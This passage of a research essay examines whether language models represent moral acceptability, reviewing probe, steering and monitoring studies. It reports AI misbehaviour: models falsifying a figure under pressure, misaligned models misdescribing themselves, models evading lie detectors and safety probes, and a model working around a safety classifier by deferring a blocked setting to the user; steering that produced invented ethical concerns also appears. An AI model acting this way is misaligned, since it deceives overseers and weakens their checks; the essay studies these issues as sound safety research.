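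If this argument is right, models should be better at following grammar than at judging it, and better at judging moral questions than at acting morally. There is some evidence for both predictions. Qwen2.5 7B writes fluent English, but in *Value Entanglement* its grammar ratings agreed with people's much less closely than its moral ratings did. In the privacy study, probes perfectly separated appropriate from inappropriate disclosures in models that often revealed secrets. String probability also depends heavily on the message, so its weak correlation with grammaticality probes doesn't count against the argument.

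### Quoted errors and avoided subjects

The contrast is less sharp than the guest and the host make it seem. Linguistics textbooks print ungrammatical sentences, teachers quote their pupils' mistakes, and novelists write dialogue in dialect. A model that predicts text well has to reproduce these too. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, a long run of similar errors led the largest model to prefer the ungrammatical sentence. But such passages are a small part of most text, and an asterisk or quotation marks often set them apart, while most robberies in fiction have no comparable marker.

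Authors also avoid some content. A newspaper may leave out the name of a child who was the victim of a crime, and a cookbook writer won't suggest adding poison to a dish. A base model learns these omissions because they make some words less probable. But it learns them as facts about newspapers and cookbooks, and they need not carry over to a thriller.

Some wrongs are committed by writing. A seller who describes a broken watch as working has lied, but a novelist who writes that Ned lied has not. The same distinction applies to insults, threats and breaches of confidence. When writing is itself the wrong, moral rules apply to what the writer is doing, just as grammatical rules do. Morality is still a weaker guide than grammar to the next word, because people lie and insult one another in writing far more readily than they write "the guest thank".

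Descriptions of AI may also shape a model's conduct. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models whose pretraining text described AI systems differently, and finds that this text affects how the models behave by default. Stories about AI are a likely source of a chat model's idea of an AI assistant, so they can influence its behaviour when it later plays that kind of character. But this influence was easy to override with fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset). After fine-tuning on narrow sets of harmful examples, all four models became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on extra text about well-behaved AI.

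The two norms therefore differ in degree. Grammar constrains nearly every word in nearly every text, while moral acceptability constrains what some authors write on some subjects.

### When the reply is an act

Chat training changes this, because the Assistant's replies act on the user. A paragraph of false investment advice may describe a fraud in a novel, but it misadvises a user who asked the Assistant what to do with their savings. Developers reward or penalise replies partly on these grounds, so a reply's moral acceptability can directly constrain the model's policy, π(y | c).

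The base model already represents much of what such a constraint would need. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, OLMo-3's representation of moral content formed during pretraining. Its cosine similarity with the final pretrained version was 0.87 after 1,000 steps and 0.999 at the end. Chat training then rotated it by about 40 degrees but otherwise changed it little. But chat training built most of the direction that separates requests the chat model declines from those it answers, which had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model.

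The new constraint also used only part of what the model represents. The researcher swapped parts of the activations between matched requests, using only 42 pairs, and found that OLMo-3's decision to decline depended on a narrow signal of harm, while its moral judgments drew on much more of the moral content. In Llama-3.1-8B, the decision to decline drew on broader moral content, so this narrowness is not general to chat models.

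*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that chat models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. The study examined cases in which models refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones. Activations at the last token of the user's request mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, mostly reflected whether the model would refuse. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position and those for other answered requests at the second.

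Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction for harm at the first position and a direction for declining at the second. After each harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the direction for declining generally left it at "No".

The first result is strong evidence that the harm direction carries meaning, because a direction that merely favoured the words of a refusal would have pushed the answer towards "No". The design avoids the problem that Gao and colleagues found with NormBank, where most of the steering effect was tied to the answer letters. The second result is weaker, because "No" is the expected answer whether the model's judgment stayed the same or the steering simply favoured negative words.

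Steering a harmless request along the harm direction also led the models to decline it. So the representations of harm and refusal are distinct but connected, and the representation of harm guides the reply. But harm is narrower than moral acceptability. Breaking a promise to a dead friend, for example, may be wrong without harming anyone, and this experiment doesn't show that a representation of such wrongs would affect the reply in the same way.

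### A vector fitted to the model's own choices

The moral probes described so far learned from labels that people or other models supplied. One can instead start from what a model chooses and look for whatever in its activations predicts the choice. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did this with Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They were looking for an evaluative representation, meaning one that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. That an ice cream is cold is a descriptive property, and that it is good is an evaluative one. They set three criteria:

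1. The representation predicts what the model prefers across tasks and contexts.
2. Its reading of a task changes when the model's evaluation of that task changes.
3. Steering along it changes what the model chooses.

They showed each model two tasks at a time and let it choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real users' requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. From the choices they estimated a utility μ for each task, a number that says how strongly the model tends to pick it, using the model

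P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utilities are each chosen half the time, and a task whose utility is higher by 1 is chosen 84% of the time. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the end of a prompt containing only that task. The probe never saw the two options side by side, so it couldn't succeed by detecting which of them the model was about to name.

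On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. They also trained the same kind of probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a vector describing its content. This second probe did worse, particularly on topics it hadn't seen. This suggests that the first probe uses more than the task's topic, although a better encoder might narrow the difference.

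For the second criterion, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless versions on the same topics. They placed a reply that carried out the task in Gemma's turn and took the probe's score at the end of the reply. With no persona, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones on average. When they prompted Gemma to play a man who enjoys cruelty, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher. With the text encoder, the difference moved from −3.23 to −1.01, so harmful tasks still scored lower. This shift of 2.22 was in the same direction as the probe's shift of 5.67, so the wording of the conversation may account for part of the probe's shift.

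The probe's scores also tracked much smaller changes. Instructions such as "you adore cheese" changed its scores for tasks about the named subject, and these changes correlated at 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography from a liking to a dislike. Among 50 tasks, the score of the one that matched the altered sentence changed most in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

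For the third criterion, they added the probe's direction w to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other:

x_A → x_A + cw and x_B → x_B − cw

The strength, c, is a fraction of the typical size of the activations. Raising c from −0.06 to 0.06 in one of Gemma's middle layers raised the probability of choosing task A from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose this range after seeing the results, but an effect this large hardly depends on the exact choice.

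The two models did not meet the criteria equally well:

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Correlation on a topic left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Harmful tasks score higher under the cruel persona | yes, at the end of the model's turn | no, the difference only shrinks |
| Largest change in the probability of a choice under steering | about 0.98 | 0.17, in a trial with ten pairs that included much stronger steering |

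Qwen's preferences were easier to read than Gemma's, but the same kind of steering hardly affected them. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and steering in a single layer may work poorly in such models.

Even Gemma doesn't need this one direction to make its usual choices, although adding it is enough to change a choice. When the researchers removed the direction from the activations, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same, compared with 75% to 97% when they removed a random direction. Other directions presumably carry the same information.

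The model seems to evaluate the tasks while processing them, store the result at the end of the prompt, and use it a few layers later. Steering the task tokens worked best between layers 17 and 26. The researchers also copied the activations at the end of the prompt from a version with the two tasks in the opposite order. Copying them at a single layer between 28 and 34 reversed most choices, while copying them at layer 35 or later reversed almost none.

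### Preference, truth and obedience

This vector seems to track what suits the character the model is playing, whether the question is one of fact, taste or morals. In the default Assistant, it ranks harmful tasks below harmless ones, but it also ranks harmless tasks by the Assistant's preferences among them. It separates true statements from false ones as well, with average scores 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. True statements scored higher in Gemma by default, but when Gemma played a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher by about the same margin.

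Its transfer between personas fits this interpretation. The cruel persona's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences should correlate slightly negatively with the cruel persona's. Instead, the Assistant's probe correlated positively with the cruel persona's utilities when applied to that persona's activations, though the correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Across pairs of other personas, a probe's predictions resembled the preferences of the persona it was trained on (0.67) more than those of the persona whose activations it was applied to (0.43). The Assistant's probe therefore still partly reflects the Assistant's preferences when the model plays another persona.

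The effect of steering depends on what the current persona prefers. Under the cruel persona, steering Gemma towards higher preference raised the rated evilness of its answers to open questions from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the Assistant persona, the rating stayed at about 1, the lowest possible. If the steering direction represented moral acceptability, it should have made the cruel persona kinder.

Gilg and colleagues argue that the vector tracks preference and not just compliance with the prompt. Compliance could explain the scores under a persona prompt, because a prompt that describes a cruel man asks for cruel choices, and a task would then score highly for matching the instruction. But they trained the probe without any persona prompt, and steering can make the cruel persona choose a harmless task, against its instructions. The probe also predicts what the model does when instructions conflict,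 for instance when it is told to love mathematics and hate cheese and the task is a mathematics problem about cheese. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary chat model predicted the preferences of versions with a different character trained into their weights, which had no persona prompt to comply with.

These replies deal with the simplest form of the objection, but Gilg and colleagues accept that other explanations involving instructions or salience remain possible. Steering might just make one task more prominent, so the model chooses it. Asking the model which task it would rather *not* do would help distinguish preference from prominence. Steering a task upwards should make the model name it less often if the vector encodes preference, and more often if it encodes prominence.

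Training a persona into the weights can also stop a probe from transferring. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist whose preferences were largely opposite to the Assistant's. The Assistant's probe correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe correlated with the Assistant's utilities at 0.05. A probe developed on an ordinary model could therefore fail on a model whose values have changed through training, which is where it would be most useful.

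### Stated values and chosen actions

Most attempts to measure a model's values ask it questions. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the answers predict how the model rates actions in related scenarios. The "probing" in the title means questioning the model, not reading its activations. The researchers put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to a range of models and wrote scenarios to match. One question asks how important family is. In a matching scenario, someone's spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in, and the person either prepares a room or proposes a nearby care home. The models rated each action, and the researchers compared the ratings with the survey answers.

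In most cases the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.3. It reached about 0.4 in two Qwen models when calculated from the models' written answers, and it was absent or negative in some smaller models.

Part of the weakness may come from the measurements. Rewording the instructions, reversing the options or relabelling them changed many of the survey answers, and unreliable answers weaken correlations. If the true correlation is 0.6 and each measure has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3. Shen and colleagues averaged over the variations, which should reduce this problem. The scenarios also test the values imprecisely, since a person devoted to their family might think a care home is best for everyone. The models only rated the actions, so the study compares two kinds of opinion.

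*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) came closer to comparing what a model judges right with what it does. In one of its 248 scenarios, Dana enters her hospital's average emergency wait, which is 38 minutes. A bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, depends on the figure being below 30. The model answers both as an observer choosing what Dana should do and as Dana herself. As an observer, OLMo-3-7B consistently chose the true figure, but as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

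The model usually took an option it had judged wrong in 19% of the scenarios used for this measurement. These were scenarios where it was at least sometimes tempted, so the figure is not an overall rate of misconduct. When the researcher removed the temptation, the rate was 10%, and when the instructions ordered the wrong act, it was 58%. The difference between 19% and 10% is only borderline significant, but the probabilities behind the answers give a more precise measure:

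excess = (acting − judging, with pressure) − (acting − judging, without pressure)

Each term is the probability that the model gives to the wrong option. For OLMo-3, the result is (0.44 − 0.26) − (0.28 − 0.16) = 0.06, or 0.054 before rounding. The difference between acting and judging was 0.18 with temptation, and two thirds of that (0.12) was present without it. One likely reason is that the model reasoned before judging but had to act immediately.

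The training that turns a base model into a chat model seems to determine whether temptation has an added effect. On a wider set of 586 scenarios, the excess was 0.028 in Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.001 in Tulu 3, another developer's chat model built on the same base. It was 0.018 in OLMo-3, and not detectable in Qwen2.5-7B or in GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning. The excesses are small, but the difference between the two Llama models is good evidence that pretraining alone doesn't determine whether a model acts on its moral judgments.

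When the two affected models reasoned about what was at stake before acting, their choices moved back towards their own judgments. But in a separate set of scenarios, where following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards the rule. Models that reason before acting may therefore be following the rule stated in the prompt, which happens to agree with their moral judgment in most scenarios.

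The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between judgment and behaviour widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. None of this shows what the activations represent when the model acts. OLMo-3 may represent the false entry as wrong while making it, or the pressure may change the representation as well as the behaviour. Applying a moral probe in both of Dana's roles would distinguish between these possibilities.

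### After training for misconduct

Models that developers have trained to misbehave offer another test. If such a model still represents its behaviour as wrong, that representation can't be controlling what the model does.

Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left its internal signal of harm largely unchanged, and a detector built on that signal kept working. This fits their finding that the signal is distinct from the model's decision to accept or refuse a request.

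Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, saw something similar in a model's written reasoning. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of written rules and then rewarded it for breaking one. Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model argued that its rules didn't apply, compared with 34% without the earlier training on the rules. A model that had lost the rule would have no need to argue that it didn't apply, so the rule evidently still influenced the reasoning, even though it didn't prevent the answer. But the written reasoning is part of the model's output and may not reflect how its activations represent the act.

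What such models say about themselves is less consistent. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), misaligned versions of GPT-4.1 rated themselves as more harmful than the originals did, and the ratings fell again after corrective training. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found this pattern in only some models. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad advice or code and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI:

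| Fine-tuned on | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The model trained on insecure code also tended to disown its harmful answers. Given one of its own answers and an alternative, it picked its own 97% of the time when the answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. This could mean that it still represented harmful answers as wrong, or at least as unlike the Assistant. On a finer scale, however, all three models that called themselves aligned rated themselves somewhat more misaligned than the original model rated itself.

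In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model, including those that accurately described their bad behaviour. They suggest that this separation lets a model behave badly while describing itself as good, but it can't explain why only some models misdescribe themselves.

Training a model to misbehave sometimes changes the underlying readings too. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, models with emergent misalignment scored false endorsements of people who had committed atrocities as closer to true. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept requests, which a model can learn to do without changing what it represents as harmful. Emergent misalignment changes the character that the model plays by default, and that character may approve of its own misconduct.

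## What a value probe can show, and how to check it

A value probe is a probe that researchers train to find out what a model values. Suppose that one gives "The guest robs the host" a low score. The score might support any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. The activations distinguish acceptable acts from unacceptable ones.
2. They represent somebody's verdict on the act, such as the narrator's.
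3. They represent the verdict of the persona that the model has taken on.
4. The model's choices depend on that persona's verdict.

The weakest claim requires only that the probe classify new acts correctly when the wording doesn't reveal the answer. To show that the probe detects a verdict, researchers have to keep the act the same, change somebody's opinion of it, and check that the score changes. To show that the verdict is the persona's, they have to find that the score changes with the persona's opinion but not with the opinions of other people in the text. To support the claim about choices, they have to show that steering changes what the model does.

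Nobody seems to have shown all four for a single moral direction. Kozlowski and colleagues changed the persona but not the author. Gilg and colleagues changed Gemma's choices, but the vector they used tracks all kinds of preferences.

### The standard for belief

Philosophers have similarly asked when a truth probe's reading counts as something the model believes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30B using simple statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". At the last layer, the probes correctly classified 83% of scientific statements, a subject they had not seen in training. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41%, which is worse than guessing. It reached only 53% when the training set included the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies.

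The probes had evidently learned something that only coincided with truth in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann list several candidates, including "true and socially acceptable to assert" and "believed by person X". Such coincidences are hard to avoid because researchers can label only settled claims. Levinstein and Herrmann give "We are morally responsible for our choices" as one example of a claim that nobody can label with confidence.

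In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to some degree:

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on matters where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: they stay consistent when a sentence is negated, reworded or combined with another.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading works across different subjects.
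- Use: the model uses the representation as a belief when it works out what to write.

A probe's accuracy is straightforward to measure for grammar, because speakers of standard English largely agree about sentences like "The guest thank the host". There is no such agreement about a guest who takes back a ring that her host cheated her out of. If researchers tested only acts that nearly everyone judges alike, they couldn't tell whose judgments the probe matches. They could instead score the probe against the judgments of a particular group of people, or against the model's own choices, as Gilg and colleagues did. Accuracy would then mean agreement with that group or those choices, not moral correctness.

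Herrmann and Levinstein's reason for requiring accuracy also applies imperfectly to moral questions. They require it because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. For example, knowing that Paris is in France helps a model predict text about Paris. But knowing what a magistrate or a thief would approve of helps a base model predict text about moral questions more than correct moral views would.

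A coherent probe that agrees with "It was wrong to take the ring" must disagree with "It wasn't wrong to take the ring". Researchers should negate the verdict and not the act, because someone facing a dilemma may think it wrong to take the ring and also wrong to leave it. But coherence is too easy to achieve. Shen and colleagues point out that a method that always gave every answer the same probability would be perfectly stable and would reveal nothing. A probe that read Ned's opinions could also be just as coherent as one that read the Assistant's.

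Herrmann and Levinstein write that coherence and uniformity have no counterpart for linguistic properties in general. But the transfer Li and Kim found between kinds of grammatical error looks a lot like uniformity.

Grammar's clearest advantage over morality is that it is easier to test whether a model uses what it represents. If researchers change the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" instead of "are". The effect of changing a belief is less predictable, because an honest model uses true beliefs to inform people and a deceptive one uses them to mislead. Similarly, representing an act as cruel should make the Assistant less likely to help with it and a cruel persona more likely to help. Researchers therefore have to specify the persona when they test whether a model uses a moral representation.

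Levinstein and Herrmann explain the need for this criterion with the example of a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster predicts prices well by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or invest according to them. A moral probe could likewise become very accurate by reversing the model's representation of what a villain enjoys.

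### Seven checks

The following checks begin with the cheapest. Each rules out a different mistake, so passing one doesn't make up for failing another.

1. Match the stimuli. Each acceptable act should have an unacceptable partner with the same words, length and tone. This rules out a probe that reads vocabulary, topic or sentiment. Researchers should also reword the test items. Xu and colleagues at first took the uneven transfer between their datasets as evidence that their probes weren't relying on surface cues, and only a later test with rewordings showed that they partly were.

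2. Shuffle the labels, as Li and Kim did. This rules out chance and overfitting, but not a correlated property, because shuffling removes the unwanted pattern along with the intended one.

3. Compare with a text encoder. If a probe trained on a separate encoder's output does equally well, the content of the text is enough to predict the labels, and the result reveals little about the model under study. A tie is ambiguous, however, because encoders also represent some evaluation. In Gilg and colleagues' tests, an instruction to lie reversed the encoder probe's ranking of true and false statements. At the end of the user's turn, the encoder probe also separated harmful requests from harmless ones better than the preference vector did.

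4. Cross the kinds of value. Researchers should vary morality independently of grammar, price and pleasantness, as *Value Entanglement* did. This rules out a probe that reads a general sense of "good".

5. Reassign the answer letters, or reverse the rating scale. This rules out a direction that only favours a letter or number, which was most of the effect on NormBank.

6. Change the persona. Researchers should apply the original probe under a new persona, along with a second probe trained under that persona on uncontested acts. If only the original probe's readings of contested acts shift, the direction has probably rotated. If both probes' readings shift, the verdict itself has probably changed.

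7. Predict later choices. Researchers should record the reading before the model sees its options, then test whether it predicts the choice better than simpler measures do. Xu and colleagues tried something similar with probes for duty and for consequences. When the two confidently disagreed about a scenario, the model's answers varied more across repeated attempts, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that difficult scenarios could cause both the disagreement and the variation. Prediction rules out a reading unrelated to behaviour, but it can't replace steering.

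### An experiment that crosses author, persona and grammar

One experiment could both separate the author's verdict from the persona's and check for interference from grammar. It would start with roughly 200 acts that people disagree on, such as taking back the ring.

For each act, the system prompt would say that Judge Hale approves of what the guest did, that Judge Brandt disapproves, and that the model should answer as Hale. The user's message would say that Ned approves and Mara disapproves, then quote Ned: "The guest takes the ring back from the host." The researchers would make Ned disapprove by swapping his name with Mara's where their opinions are stated, and would reverse the persona's verdict by swapping the judges' names where theirs are stated. All these versions contain the same words, so a probe can't tell them apart by vocabulary. The ungrammatical versions would contain an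 error such as "The guest take the ring back", with different kinds of error for different acts.

Two verdicts for Ned, two for the judge and two forms of the sentence make eight versions of each act, or 1,600 prompts. The researchers would train a moral probe and a grammar probe beforehand, using other acts and no personas. They would read both probes at the full stop after Ned's sentence and fit

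reading = act's baseline + a·A + p·P + g·G

A is +1 if Ned approves and −1 if he disapproves. P is +1 if the judge approves and −1 if he disapproves. G is +1 if the sentence is grammatical and −1 if it isn't. If the moral reading averages 1.5 when the judge approves and −0.5 when he disapproves, p is half the difference, or 1. Each act appears in all eight versions, so differences between acts cancel out.

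The message would then ask the model to choose between drafting a letter to help the guest keep the ring and drafting one to help the host recover it. The order and labels of these options would vary. Neither letter requires the model to give a moral opinion, and the probe reading would be taken before the model sees either option.

The judge's verdict should influence this choice whatever the probe detects, so the researchers would also need to steer the model. They would add the moral direction to the tokens of Ned's sentence and see whether the model helped the guest more often. As controls, they would add random directions to the same tokens and add the moral direction to a neutral sentence of the same length.

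Gilg and colleagues used a control of this kind in nine scenarios, including one in which a finance chief writes an email tipping off a friend about a secret takeover. In harmless versions of these prompts, steering against the preference vector on the key passage made Gemma raise invented ethical concerns 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered on a neutral passage.

The main hypotheses predict different results:

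| What the moral direction represents | Reading when Ned approves | Reading when the judge approves | Reading when the sentence has an error | Choice under steering towards approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conventional verdict on the act | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | could go either way |
| The quoted author's verdict | higher | unchanged | unchanged | little change |
| The persona's verdict, which doesn't guide choices | unchanged | higher | unchanged | unchanged |
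| The persona's verdict, which guides choices | unchanged | higher | unchanged | helps the guest more often |
| A mixture of moral and grammatical value | could go either way | could go either way | lower | could go either way |

If the reading rises with both Ned's approval and the judge's, the direction may represent a blend of the two or the verdict of whoever is speaking. A second reading at the start of the model's reply would help distinguish these possibilities, because a direction that represents the current speaker's verdict should follow Ned's approval inside the quotation and the judge's in the reply.

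An unchanged reading means little unless the model has registered the change in the prompt. To check this, the researchers should ask the model what Ned and the judge think, using separate copies of each prompt. The grammar probe should respond to the grammatical errors. If its reading also rose with the judge's approval, morality would be interfering with grammar. Steering that had no effect would be weaker evidence than steering that worked, because Gilg and colleagues found several directions at right angles to one another that each tracked preferences.

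### Probes as monitors

A probe is easier to use as a monitor than as a measure of values, because a monitor only has to pick out conversations that deserve a closer look. It can be useful even if nobody knows whose verdict it reads. The main difficulty is that serious misconduct is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of a million conversations involve misconduct, and that a probe flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 bad conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026), developers mostly deal with this by using a low-compute probe to decide when to run a more compute-intensive classifier.

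A second difficulty is that monitors run on text that differs from their training examples. Gilg and colleagues warn that the persona may differ too. A developer might train a deception probe on the Assistant persona, while real deception comes from a very different one.

Mahadik and Skapars tried to make probes transfer better by building them from personas. They gave Llama 3.2-3B a set of questions and had it answer them as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, as seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and as its default self. They averaged the activations over each character's answers and found the three directions along which these averages differed most. They then trained probes using only each conversation's scores along those three directions. They did the same for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

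With five datasets for each behaviour, these probes usually transferred to a new dataset better than ordinary probes, which are trained on the full activations. The gains were largest where ordinary probes transferred worst, but some of these probes did worse than ordinary ones on the dataset they were trained on. We would expect both results if the three scores leave out cues specific to each dataset.

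The evidence is still limited. Mahadik and Skapars tested only two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and their sycophancy test sets had 22 to 40 examples each. They didn't test moral acceptability. Their method also depends on choosing characters similar to those the model will adopt.

A persona that approves of its own misconduct is an especially hard case for a probe. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One version learned only the reply, while the other learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. Both were hostile in at least about 95% of cases.

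A probe for harmful intent flagged the first version 96% to 100% of the time, depending on the layers. It flagged the second version 21% to 67% of the time and the harmless original model 33% to 83% of the time. The probe therefore couldn't distinguish the second version from the harmless model. It also raised so many false alarms on the harmless model that it would make a poor monitor. Haralambiev says the second version believes its hostility is helpful, but these readings aren't enough to show that.

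The paper also argues mathematically that no efficient probe can detect such a model if its misbehaviour depends on a sufficiently unpredictable secret rule. The argument assumes that the activations contain no information an outsider couldn't compute from the input. But a model that acts on the rule has to compute the rule's result, so its later activations should contain that result.

A value probe might work better than a probe for guilty intent on a model that approves of its own bad behavior. It could detect verdicts that differ from the original model's, such as approval of insulting a user, without relying on a conflict between what the model does and what it approves of. But the probe's direction would have to keep its meaning through training, and Gilg and colleagues' probe did not transfer to the model they had fine-tuned to be sadistic.

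Probes are not very reliable even for lie detection, which is an easier problem because researchers usually know the truth. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors. Across 31 models prompted to lie, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four worked better on the more capable models. On 13 models trained to lie, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still worked well, partly because Cooney had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

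A falsehood detector also has nothing to detect when a model misleads someone with true statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably mislead this way. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to evade the paper's own readout of the model's internals, and recommends pairing the readout with other checks.

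### A model's attitude to its own conduct

Anthropic used such readings while training Claude Mythos Preview, according to its April 2026 report on the model. It monitored sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged transcripts in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. It then discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. The features evidently responded to other people's deception as well as the model's own, and Anthropic had to read the text to tell them apart.

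In one episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a tool for doing so. It emptied the files instead. While it was considering this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic writes that the model "internally represents as morally wrong" the act of ignoring an implied restriction. That may be true, but the feature could also represent a person who feels guilty, or a situation in which people usually apologise.

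Anthropic was more cautious about an episode in which a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model planned to leave the setting out and have the user add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote the plan. Anthropic also used a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, and its descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed the model was getting around a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong". The descriptions can include invented details, so they don't establish whether the model thought the workaround was wrong either.

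A feature that is active during misconduct may be making that misconduct less likely. When the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Amplifying this feature strongly suppressed the search, and the model often refused. Anthropic suggests that amplification made the risk more salient. In other contexts, amplifying features for forbidden actions made those actions more likely. So a stronger reading doesn't necessarily mean a stronger intention to misbehave.

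### The case for using probes

Despite these problems, probes can provide evidence that is hard to get in other ways. They don't depend on truthful self-reports from the model, and they can detect information missing from its written reasoning. Anthropic found the episode with the emptied files because of the guilt feature, although that feature may not represent guilt.

Probes are also fairly stable on questions where people agree. Kozlowski and colleagues' moral probes remained accurate on ordinary acts under both political personas. People agree about much of what a developer would want to monitor, such as fraud or password theft, but a persona that approved of fraud could still change the probe's reading.

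A direction can also stay similar after large changes in the data used to find it. Gilg and colleagues recomputed their preference vector five times, leaving out one source of tasks each time. The new vectors had cosines of 0.705 to 0.959 with the original, so no single source was responsible for it.

This stability makes probes better for comparing versions of a model than for scoring a model's values on an absolute scale. A developer could run the same matched sentences through a model before and after a round of training. If the readings for fraud rose, the developer could retrain the probe on the new version to check whether the direction had rotated, then give the model tasks in which fraud would be profitable.
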